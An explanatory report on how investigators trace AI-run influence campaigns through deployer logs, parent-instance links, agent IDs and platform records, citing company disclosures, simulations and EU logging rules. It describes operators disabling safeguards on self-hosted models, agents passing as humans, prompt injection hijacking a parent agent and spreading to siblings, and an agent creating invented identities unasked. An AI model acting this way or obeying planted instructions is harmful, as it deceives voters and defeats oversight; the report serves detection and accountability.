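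The nine influence cases in the September 2026 report give much more detail about how investigators linked activity. For instance, 70 fake news websites took different political positions in different countries, but their operator had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all behind a single deployment, with an identifier linked to one account. Anthropic traced the operation to a French advertising agency. The websites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, supported by 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. Most of those fake accounts also dated from June and July 2025.

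In another operation, participants impersonated an Iranian activist and held political conversations with his contacts. They did not share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they used the same AI agent platform, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. Anthropic linked the activity to an Iranian opposition group in exile and identified at least four people who worked for the group's media outlets. It suspected that the operation was centrally directed but couldn't verify to what extent.

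All evidence from shared instructions carries that uncertainty. According to the report, central files allowed people to produce content for the same campaign without coordinating or even knowing about one another. Their instances would look like siblings, although each person had started a separate root instance. An investigator could correctly connect the instances to one campaign but would be wrong to infer that a single instance had created them all.

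Some operators identified themselves. Users of three Iranian accounts connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but told Claude where they worked and uploaded documents with their institutions' branding. In other cases, Anthropic found Claude's exact words in published text. For example, a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa matched Claude's output completely, and a log search would find a match like that.

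Anthropic also used outside tips. It began investigating a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group. A tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to its service after a ban led Anthropic to a campaign in Kenya. The operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets and used the same template to advertise shops. Searching for the template would have connected both kinds of work to one person, but an investigator would still have had to separate the political work from the commercial.

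### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's published cases show that a deployer may see only a small part of a campaign. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that OpenAI had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian users mostly wrote reports to unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI investigated the activities mentioned in these reports and found that stories placed in established media appeared to have reached more people than the fake social media accounts had.

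The Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that local employees seem to have written much of its published material in good faith, without knowing who employed them. The operatives did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Searching OpenAI's logs for the centre's articles would have missed much of the campaign, but the internal reports described work that never passed through ChatGPT. Grouping by behaviour could also have treated the employees as knowing participants, because their work served the campaign and would have matched its subjects and timing.

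The Iranian cluster was easier to connect to published text. Its operators used seven fake journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names at about a dozen outlets. A shared false name can link articles that have nothing else in common, as long as the operator keeps using it. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

An investigation can also start from promotional material and trace it to its source. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI's models had not written the institute's website content. The investigators started with AI-generated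 social media posts and traced them to the site.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is a useful example of weighing behavioural links. A cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, had produced comments and cartoons about American technology policy. OpenAI found these on X, then noticed other X accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. None of these other accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of OpenAI's logs could not have connected them to the cluster.

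OpenAI connected the two sets of accounts through their behaviour on X. Accounts in the second set repeatedly interacted with and amplified accounts in the first. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that quoted the post and judged them all inauthentic. All were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. Together these signals are fairly persuasive, because an ordinary post would normally attract at least some ordinary users.

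OpenAI was more cautious about a link to an earlier Chinese operation. One of the X accounts had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in that operation had also shared, but OpenAI decided that this was not enough to establish a connection. That seems right, since anyone can download and repost an image.

The companies disclosed more about where operators came from than about how they joined one account to another:

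| Disclosure | Signals described | Details left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 summary | Political personas, and Claude's decisions about what each should do | The signals that first exposed the operation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Repeated prompts and formats, shared hosting, publication times, users' own statements, outside tips | What connected the 29 Bangladeshi accounts, and the rules in its automated detection |
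| OpenAI, June 2026 | Prompt language, VPN use, uploaded work reports, interactions and creation dates on X | The number of ChatGPT accounts in each cluster, and what connected them to one another |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Prompt language, VPN use, internal reports, names of fake personas | The outlets that published the Iranian articles, and who ran that operation |

None of Anthropic's nine influence cases mentions a shared payment card or bank account. The company may have used such evidence and kept it private, since a published signal is easier for the next operator to avoid. Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report gives a false-alarm rate for its methods. Outsiders can check the public posts and websites, but not how many innocent accounts looked similar at first.

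Companies can make up for some of what they can't see by exchanging leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp, which presumably had evidence from its own service that OpenAI lacked. A good lead also makes the narrow searches in the error arithmetic possible, because the deployer doesn't have to compare millions of accounts.

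### Tests in which the true links are known

Researchers can avoid incomplete lists by simulating a campaign, since they know which accounts they put into it. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, placed language-model agents in a shared online environment, some as ordinary users and some as operators of an influence campaign. The researchers measured the scale, intensity and timing of the operators' cooperation, and how far their hashtag spread. The operators reproduced key forms of coordination seen in real campaigns without human intervention.

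This result is encouraging for detection because it suggests that AI-run accounts can leave some of the same traces as human-run ones. It also makes coordination weaker evidence of a common origin. If agents with a common goal can coordinate without human direction, two of them may behave as a team even though different people started them. The measurements describe the agents' behaviour and don't show how accurate a detector would be.

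Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a much larger simulation with three kinds of actor. Civilians are the audience, operators post on behalf of the campaign, and a manager privately guides the operators but doesn't post. The campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. At each step, the selected actors see part of a simulated social network and choose an action, which the software checks before carrying it out.

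The software records each actor's role, the manager's guidance, the operators' actions and which civilians encountered each post. A researcher can trace a change in a civilian's simulated opinion through a particular post to the operator that wrote it. This is close to the complete record an investigator of a real campaign would want, although it shows who directed whom rather than which instance created which. The design also has no long lines of descent, because there is only one manager.

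The main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and the largest run had 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Olejnik and colleagues repeated each main experiment 13 times and compared it with a matching run without a campaign. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised simulated trust in Russia by 0.13 and lowered simulated trust in public institutions by 0.34. These figures depend on a formula the researchers chose and on a language model's ratings of how persuasive each post was, and the researchers make no claim about persuasion in the real world.

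They didn't test a detector either. They calculated a score for coordinated posting, which was 1.000 in every run of both main experiments, but they reported it only for runs that contained a campaign. The score can't help find operators if ordinary users reach it too, so a test would also need the score for runs without a campaign.

Someone could use IO Factory for such a test by giving a detector only the public posts and interactions, then comparing the groups it finds with the hidden roles. The false-alarm rate might not carry over to real people, because a language model also plays the civilians (Gemma 4 31B in the reported runs). Human users may differ from one another in ways the simulated civilians don't, and they also form fan clubs and political parties, which could cause false alarms.

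Operators make up one in eleven accounts in all of these runs, which would also make the detector look more accurate than it would be on a platform where operators are rarer. A detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 950 of the 1,000 operators in a main experiment and 100 of the 10,000 civilians, so about 90% of its flags would be right. On the platform with a million accounts, less than 9% of the same detector's flags were right. To reproduce those conditions, researchers would need 999,000 civilians for 1,000 operators, about ten times as many civilians as in the largest run so far.

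## When linking fails, and what can still be recovered

A complete link between two instances requires someone other than the user to observe that one created the other, record the link, pass it on to whoever runs the next instance, keep it until an investigator asks, and agree to disclose it. A user running a campaign could delete or invent any record that exists only on their own machine.

A law or contract can oblige a company to record, pass on, keep and disclose links, but a company can't record an event it never sees. Chan and colleagues accept that deployers won't be able to detect every new instance. The table below runs from the easiest setting to the hardest, and observation is the condition that fails from the third row onwards.

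| Setting | Condition most likely to fail | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer runs every instance | Keeping or disclosing the record | Usually the whole line of descent |
| Several deployers cooperate | Passing on the link, or disclosure by one of them | Each company's part of the chain |
| A user's own software combines instances from several deployers | Observation, because no deployer sees the combination | Separate logs with matching text and times |
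| A user copies text by hand into a new instance | Observation of the link, although a deployer sees both instances | The same text in both logs |
| A user runs the model on owned or rented machines | Observation, and therefore all the others | Accounts, posts, network and payment records, and the machines themselves |

### One deployer, or several that cooperate

A single deployer can observe and record every instance it starts, so the main risk is that the record is gone or inaccessible when an investigator needs it. With several deployers, investigators can trace the full chain only until the shortest retention period ends. Suppose Acme keeps its links for a year and Birch deletes them after 30 days. If a voter reports a message after 45 days, Acme can still show that manager 13 requested 50 writers, but Birch no longer has a record of which of them wrote to the voter.

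If Acme won't disclose its records, an investigator can still use Birch's to group the writers, but can't find out who started the campaign. If Birch refuses, Acme can identify the user, but the investigator can't see what the writers produced. A court can order disclosure only from companies in its jurisdiction.

Resale causes a similar problem even when one company runs all the models. A deployer often sells access to a business that builds its own product, such as a marketing app, and sells it to the public. The deployer's records then lead to that business, and only the business knows which customer ran the campaign. Chan and colleagues note that the deployer would have to work with the business to get IDs to the end user.

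### Software that a user runs

Chan and colleagues give the example of a user-run system, C, that combines the outputs of two deployer-run instances, A and B. Suppose C asks A, run by Acme, for a list of arguments, then sends them to B, run by Birch, with a thousand requests for personal messages. Acme and Birch each have an accurate record of what their customer requested, but the connection between the requests exists only in C, so both A and B look like root instances.

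An investigator may be able to recover this link from the text. If a message leads to one of Birch's instances, Birch can hash each run of eight words in that instance's prompt and send the hashes to Acme. A match with something Acme's model wrote a minute earlier would be good evidence that the same person used both. But Birch has to guess which companies to ask, and C could have reworded the arguments before they reached Birch.

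A user's software can also prevent a single deployer from seeing which instance created which. Many agent programs run on the user's computer and contact the deployer only when they need the model. When such a program starts a sub-agent, the deployer may see only more requests with the same API key. But each request normally repeats the conversation so far, so the deployer can sort the requests into instances by comparing how they begin. A parent instance also writes out the task it delegates, and the same words then appear at the start of the sub-agent's conversation. The deployer could reconstruct much of the tree from these matches, though it would have to analyse the contents of its customers' requests.

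Commercial operators already use this kind of setup. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence-for-hire network in Israel whose software generated comments through one AI platform's API. The network had 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its automated accounts commented on its main accounts' posts to make them look popular, a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child". The AI platform could have recorded the request for each comment, while Meta could see where the comment appeared. Investigators would need both records to connect the accounts to the instances behind them.

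### Text copied by hand

A user can also open a new chat and paste in text from an old one. Chan and colleagues point out that this bypasses the deployer's function for reloading a session, so the two instances are not linked automatically. The deployer has a record of both instances but no recorded event that connects them.

If the user pasted the text unchanged, the deployer can find it in both logs and use the timestamps to work out which instance came first. A user who summarises the old session in new words may leave no usable match. Matching text can also come from a popular template that thousands of people have pasted.

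Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could compare the inputs of different instances started by the same user, but they consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only in high-stakes cases. A deployer could limit the intrusion by comparing inputs only after other evidence connects one of the instances to a campaign. The comparison would still miss any copies of those inputs the user had pasted into another account or another company's service.

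### Self-hosted models

When an operator self-hosts a model, no deployer observes the instances, and the company that developed the model doesn't receive the prompts and can't shut the instances down. The operator's software may still keep detailed records, because many agent programs save a log for each sub-agent by default. Police who seized the machines could recover the full line of descent from these logs, but they would first have to find the operator by other means.

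Rented machines leave somewhat more evidence than owned ones. The company that rents them out normally has records of who paid, when the machines ran and which network addresses they contacted. These records can connect a machine to a customer, but they don't show how many instances ran on it or which instances created which.

The operator also loses control of the evidence as soon as an instance contacts someone. Platforms can see when accounts were active, where their connections appeared to come from and whom they contacted. A telephone company has call records, and an advertising business has records of how its customers paid. These are the kinds of records investigators have to start from, and four campaigns in 2026 show what investigators can achieve with them.

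### The campaigns reported in September 2026

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns linked to Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to the reprinted story, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, all the campaigns used freely available Chinese models to run AI agents. The agents handled every stage, from opening accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok to coordinating their posts. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a fake account. People familiar with the campaigns described them as crude.

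American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed and traced the two Israeli ones to private companies. Less is public about the Chinese campaign than about the others. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), officials said it experimented with the same basic approach.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and had nearly 80,000 followers. They posted popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Three weeks earlier, Meta had described what was probably the same network. It had removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. The Instagram accounts had about 79,400 followers.

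The two descriptions differ on how much the AI did. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, and Meta reported only that AI had generated some of the content. Meta also said it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The claim that agents created and ran the Iranian accounts therefore rests on the Times' sources, mostly unnamed, who may have had evidence from other platforms or from intelligence agencies.

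The follower count is also weak evidence of influence. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a Meta spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited". The operators sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none of these attempts succeeded.

Meta has explained only in general terms how it traced the network. The operators hid their location by connecting only through proxies and hosting services in the United States and Canada. Meta still found links to people in Iran, but it did not publish what those links were. It attributes its success against all the networks in the report to behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, which it considers hard to hide completely, even with AI.

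Its other cases show more clearly what such evidence can look like. Meta found that two Russian campaigns had outsourced work to the same contractor. In a campaign aimed at Hungary, the operators renamed several dormant pages at the same time, just before they began using them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta had earlier detected another Iranian network, of about 300 accounts and pages, partly through the network's links to Iranian operations it already knew about.

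All of this evidence would exist whether the operators rented a model from a deployer or ran their own. Investigators mainly lose the deployer's help when the model is self-hosted. Meta found the accounts that promoted the invented International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information from its own investigation. No company could have provided a similar tip from the logs of a self-hosted model.

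The best-documented attribution is to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. An American security official told the Times that the company's agents had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts responded to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted content for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye admits that it ran the accounts but denies that it was trying to influence anyone. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek is quoted describing the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*, he also conceded that IntelEye should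 have told the platforms about its tests. Meta detected and removed most of the accounts.

Posting on both sides of an election could be an experiment or an attempt to inflame the argument. The models' outputs aren't enough to tell which. IntelEye's internal plans and its instructions to its agents would be much better evidence, but with a self-hosted model, only the company has them.

Sellek and the official also disagree about where the accounts came from. According to Sellek, IntelEye bought 10,000 existing accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and gave them to its agents. This matters for tracing because a bought account's registration details lead to whoever created it. The trade in such accounts may be very large. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing for later use, when they would have an established history. If two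 campaigns buy from the same supplier, their accounts could share creation dates and phone numbers even if the operators have never met.

Investigators in these cases identified organisations and sets of accounts, which was enough for platforms to remove the accounts and for officials to name those responsible. But account records don't list the instances still running, so an investigator can't be sure that removing the known accounts has ended a campaign.

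Methods that work against crude campaigns may not work against better ones. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. Nobody knows how many campaigns have gone undetected.

### Services that ask agents for an ID

The main response to self-hosted models is to move the check to the services that agents use. An operator can run a model without anyone's permission, but its agents still need a platform, telephone company or payment firm to reach other people. Chan and colleagues suggest that these services could ask for an ID and restrict agents that don't provide one. In their example of scam calls, the telephone company could require an ID before connecting an agent to the network.

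Chan and colleagues don't recommend asking for IDs everywhere. The best candidates for ID checks are services through which an AI system can affect the world directly, such as those that make large payments or contact people. Even there, they propose limited experiments in which agents without an ID could still use the service, perhaps at a lower rate.

Suppose a platform lets each account without an ID send five messages a day to strangers. A campaign with 1,000 accounts would need 200 days to write to a million people, compared with two days if the limit were 500 messages. The lower limit would give the platform much more time to notice the campaign and more chances to receive a complaint. But an operator with 10,000 working accounts could finish in 20 days under the same limit, so it is useful only if accounts are hard to obtain.

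IDs also become more useful as more services accept them. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that an agent's ID is of little use if other parties can't recognise it. Wide adoption may not require a law. HTTPS, the standard for secure connections to websites, became the norm largely because browsers warned users about sites without it and search engines and other organisations promoted it. A large platform could similarly encourage adoption by giving agents with IDs faster access.

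### Agents that pass as people

A service can ask an agent for an ID only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services could test whether a user was human and require an ID from any user who failed. They expected these tests to become less effective, and regarded them as a stopgap until people could reliably prove they were human without revealing who they were.

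At that time, agents also had a practical reason to use an interface designed for software, because they often struggled with ordinary web pages. That reason is much weaker now. According to the Times' sources, the agents in the September campaigns could open accounts on four large platforms without human help.

Stricter tests would affect many real people. If a platform tested 10 million human users and wrongly classified 0.5% of them as agents, 50,000 people would have to prove they were human or accept restrictions. Some would be people whose behaviour looks unusual because they use a screen reader or share a connection with hundreds of others.

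Services could instead give agents what Chan and colleagues call an agent channel, which separates agents' traffic from everyone else's. This would help honest developers and make an agent found outside the channel look more suspicious. But an operator who wants an agent to pass as a nurse would have a strong reason to avoid it.

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised its activity on Amazon's website as human browsing. Amazon could sue because it knew which company had made the agent, but a platform that finds an anonymous self-hosted agent may not know whom to sue.

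Disclosure laws generally don't require AI instances to carry an ID. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. Chan and colleagues point out that those people may still not know which system it is. Since 2019, California has also prohibited using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to influence their vote. A clear label would satisfy either rule without revealing which instance wrote a message or what had created that instance. These laws could still help authorities punish an operator once investigators have found one.

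### Lent and stolen IDs

An agent may use a valid ID that was issued for a different agent. Chan and colleagues expect people to hesitate before lending their IDs, since a borrower could do lasting damage to the owner's reputation. But they also compare the problem to adults buying alcohol for minors, since an agent with a good ID could obtain something from a service, such as a phone line, and pass it to an agent without a good ID.

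The market for social media accounts suggests that some people would also sell their IDs. Technical checks offer little protection against this, because a willing owner can provide valid signatures. A service could look for unusual use, such as one private person's ID appearing in a thousand conversations at once. An investigator who traced the ID would at least find someone who had dealt with the operator or a middleman, a lead that a self-hosted model doesn't provide.

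Theft of an ID is easier to stop but more dangerous for the owner. Once the owner reports the theft, the issuer can cancel the ID and every service can reject it. Until then, the evidence points to an innocent person, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the system was wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that everyone who can see an ID should also be able to see whether it has been compromised, and that investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

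### Honest users who run their own models

Many people run their own models for good reasons, such as keeping medical notes private or saving money. If services required IDs that only large deployers could issue, these users would lose access or have to move to one of those deployers, while covert operators could continue to pass as people.

Chan and colleagues suggest a solution based on Let's Encrypt, a free service that made it easy for websites to adopt HTTPS by issuing certificates automatically. A website's software requests a certificate, passes a test showing that it controls the site's address, and installs the certificate. A similar service could work with the programs people use to run AI models, so that each new agent would automatically request an ID and attach it. Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work.

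The hardest detail is what the service would check. A website has an address that the certificate issuer can test, but an agent on a private computer has nothing equivalent. The service could confirm that an agent holds a particular secret key, which would let others recognise the agent when it returned. But only the user's software would have a record of which instance created the agent, and the service couldn't verify that record. An operator could therefore request a thousand IDs and make each agent look like a root instance.

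To prevent that, the service would have to tie IDs to something hard to obtain in bulk. If it allowed each verified person ten root IDs, an operator who wanted a thousand unconnected agents would need the cooperation or stolen identities of 100 people. Chan and colleagues note that an ID can confirm that a real person is responsible for an agent without revealing who that person is. Their proposed intermediary could hold the name, but honest users would have to trust it and lose some of the privacy that led them to run their own models.

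Payment firms are probably the easiest place to start, because banks already have to check their customers' identities, and an ID for a payment agent could build on those checks. But influence campaigns don't always need to pay for reach. The Israeli for-hire network in Meta's report had about 248,000 Instagram followers, and its operators had spent around $100 on advertising.

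## How an investigator uses the links, and what they cost in privacy

Even when services ask for IDs and deployers keep good records, no single organisation can connect a complaint to a person. Several companies each hold part of the evidence, and an investigator has to persuade or compel all of them to share it. Their records also cover many people who have done nothing wrong.

### From a scam call to a user account

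Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of telephone fraud. A user starts an AI agent and tells it to make scam calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly run by different deployers, and these call people through a telephone service. The telephone company receives each sub-agent's ID, which identifies the deployer and links to the original agent's ID. The company saves the sub-agent's ID in the call detail record, the entry it creates for each call.

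The investigation runs in the opposite direction. Some of the victims complain to the telephone company, which alerts the police. The police take the deployers' names from the IDs and contact them, and the parent links lead from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. If Birch ran the sub-agents and Acme ran the original agent, the police would need these records:

| Record | Holder | What it shows | How the police get it |
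|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The victim | The time of the call and what the caller said | The victim reports it |
| Call detail record | The telephone company | The sub-agent's ID, its deployer and the link to the original agent | The company offers it here; otherwise, through whatever order local law requires |
| Sub-agent's log | Birch | The instructions, the conversation and the parent link | Possibly with a warrant |
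| Original agent's log and user account | Acme | The user's request and the account behind it | Possibly with another warrant, perhaps in another country |

The account may be in a false name, in which case the police would have to continue with its payment and login records.

The links can also help victims who haven't complained. Once Acme has found the original agent, Acme's records should show which other sub-agents that agent requested. The telephone company can then search for every call that carried one of their IDs and warn people who have agreed to pay but haven't yet sent the money.

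A shared ID can also make it easier to stop an agent. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent malfunctions and floods several services with spam. Each service can cancel the agent's API token, but this doesn't keep the agent off services it hasn't used yet. If the services all report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can see that one agent is sending the spam and shut it down.

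A political influence campaign would be harder to investigate this way than fraud. Fraud victims lose money and have a reason to complain, while a voter who argues with an AI posing as a nurse may never suspect anything. Fraud is also a crime, so the police can seek a warrant. Writing to voters under a false name may break election law, or it may break only a platform's rules. If no law applies, an investigator has to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

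Even in the fraud case, Chan and colleagues conservatively expect that IDs would only save time. Without them, the police could still trace IP addresses if the telephone company had recorded them, though internet providers might require a warrant.

But saving time can decide a case when logs expire. Suppose both deployers delete their logs after 30 days, a victim complains ten days after the call, and each legal request takes 15 days. If the police learn about Acme only from Birch's logs, they get those logs on day 25 and Acme's response on day 40, ten days after Acme deleted its logs. If the call detail record identifies both companies, the police can send both requests on day 10 and have all the logs by day 25.

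### What investigators need besides descent

Parent links show which instances were involved, but not what happened inside them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the information investigators need to work out why an agent caused harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to do the same for cases where someone has attacked the agent.

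Activity logs are the most important item in both papers. For writer 637, a complete log would contain the instructions from manager 13, the web pages the writer read, the voter's replies and every message the writer sent. It would also contain the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. A trace can include an explicit plan to deceive. But Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always reflect the reasoning that produced the result, so investigators should treat it as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere.

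An agent's context is all the text available to the model at a given moment, and its memory is what it stores for later. An attacker's instruction may be in the context only briefly and leave no trace after the run. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend saving the full context in a form that nobody can secretly alter, along with everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. If writer 637 acted on an instruction that had been in its memory for three weeks, the record of the instruction being saved there would show where it came from.

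Investigators also need to know which tools an agent used, what it sent to them and what came back. A list of the tools available to it isn't enough. Ezell and colleagues add that the deployer should record how the agent got access to each tool, whether through the user's login, the developer's, or an account it created itself. This could be strong evidence in an influence campaign. For example, a record showing that a user gave the root instance passwords to 50 accounts under invented names would strongly undermine the user's claim to have wanted an honest survey.

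An agent's autonomy affects how much its user is likely to have known. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy that a system's design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. Suppose a system can send messages without approval, but its user approved the first 20 by hand. The user had the chance to read those 20 messages, and the approvals are much better evidence of intent than a parent link. If the agent had worked unattended for a month, investigators would have to rely more on the original instructions.

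A user might say that the request was harmless and the model went wrong. Investigators could test this by giving the same model the same inputs again. They would need the exact version of the system, settings such as the random seed, and the web pages and tool responses that the agent saw. If 100 runs all produced an ordinary survey, the user's explanation would look less likely, though a rare failure could still have occurred.

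Even complete logs can be hard to interpret. The clocks on different companies' computers may disagree, which can obscure the order of events less than a second apart. The log of an agent that controls a browser may show only that it clicked at a certain point on the screen, but an investigator needs to know that the button there was labelled "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues list recording so much information efficiently as an unsolved problem.

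Neither paper shows that its list is sufficient for a real investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues' list is based on expert judgement. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to a real security flaw, but there was too little public information to establish exactly why the agent had failed.

### Why a link shows origin but not intent

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. This is called prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. A record of which instance created which would have linked such a leak to the user's own instance, even though the user had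 done nothing.

A hijacked parent can create a campaign whose links genuinely lead to an innocent party. Suppose a charity asks its root instance to survey voters about bus services. Manager 13 creates 20 writers for the survey, then reads a web page with hidden instructions and creates 30 more that send voters the wrong polling date. The links from all 50 writers lead to the charity, but the first 20 are probably still conducting the survey, and whoever planted the instructions is responsible for the other 30. To separate the two groups, an investigator needs both the links and the time of the hijacking.

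If an attacker hijacks a child instead, its parent and siblings may not be involved. For example, a voter could reply to writer 637 with hidden instructions that make it start posting insults. But Pustozerova and colleagues warn that malicious instructions can pass from one agent to another through ordinary messages. If writer 637 included them in a report to manager 13, the manager could pass them on to the other 49 writers. The attack would then have spread from child to parent to siblings, and an investigator who relied only on the parent links might wrongly conclude that it started with the manager.

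The best approach is to find the earliest record that contains the harmful instruction and then ask who put it there:

| Where the instruction first appears | Who is probably responsible | Record that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | The user, unless somebody else had taken over the account | The root instance's log and the account's login records |
| A web page or email that a parent read | Whoever planted it | The parent's context just before it created the child |
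| A reply to one child | The sender of the reply | The child's context |
| A tool's description or response | The tool's developer or somebody who tampered with it | The tool's version and responses |
| No human instruction | Unclear; the agents may have gone wrong on their own | Reasoning traces and messages between agents |

The last row describes a real possibility. In the AI Security Institute's test, the links would have led from the invented identities to the institute, but nobody there had asked the agent to create them. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe incidents in which each component works as expected and the harm comes from how they interact.

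More than one party may be responsible. Ezell and colleagues point out that a successful prompt injection can result both from a malicious web page and from a deployer's failure to filter what its agent reads. A user who gave the agent more access than it needed may have made the damage worse.

A guilty user could also stage a hijacking by putting the campaign's instructions on an obscure web page, telling the root instance to read it, and then claiming to be the victim of an attack. Investigators should check who controlled the page and whether the instance had any ordinary reason to visit it.

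Checking an agent before any harm occurs could help settle such disputes. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could examine an agent's history for prompt injections and add a certificate to its ID if it found none. This would expose the agent's entire history to the third party. Testing the agent's behaviour instead would be less intrusive but might miss an instruction that takes effect only in certain circumstances.

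### How long deployers keep the evidence

In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI also limited how long it kept data. Both companies offered some approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default, unless the law required it.

These limits work best for campaigns that a deployer notices quickly. For instance, with a 30-day limit, the ordinary logs from the day the 70 fake news websites published their matching articles would have expired about eleven months before Anthropic's report described the operation. An outside investigator who learned of it from that report could have found logs only if the company had flagged the activity in time.

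A zero-retention contract leaves an investigator even less to work with. They might learn which customer was responsible for an instance but could not read what the instance had received or written. A deployer could still keep the parent links, since they contain none of the conversation, but the customer might object. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict conditions for these contracts could reduce some kinds of misuse, though even a trustworthy customer can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

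Ezell and colleagues recommend that deployers keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer when a case needs further investigation. They would also allow longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. Longer storage would also make sense for agents that write to large numbers of strangers.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The providers that put these systems on the market and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the organisations that use a system need to keep only the logs under their own control.

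The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the logging rules to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those meant to influence elections. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules. A commercial system already on the market when the rules begin will generally fall under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

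The logs may also lack the information that matters most for tracing. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for delegation, tool calls or changes to memory, so a company could comply without recording any parent links. They add that six months of logs may be too little when an attacker compromises a system gradually.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. They must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, according to the text in RGPD's *Reporting of serious incidents*. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect yet. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty depends on harm. If an attacker took over an agent but caused none of the harms listed in the Act,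 the provider wouldn't have to report it under this article.

Whether these rules cover an influence campaign depends on what its software is for. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence an election or people's votes, if people encounter the output directly. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters in conversation. A tool that only drafts slogans for a party to review and distribute is outside the category.

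An ordinary chatbot would usually be outside it too. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), explains that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. EPD considers it unclear how far the rules cover chatbots without such safeguards. The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

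Acme's chatbot would therefore probably not become high-risk just because somebody misused it. The campaign's own software, which connects the model to fake accounts and sends messages to voters, fits the definition much better. But the campaign's operator might then be legally responsible for those logs, and would have a strong motive to delete them.

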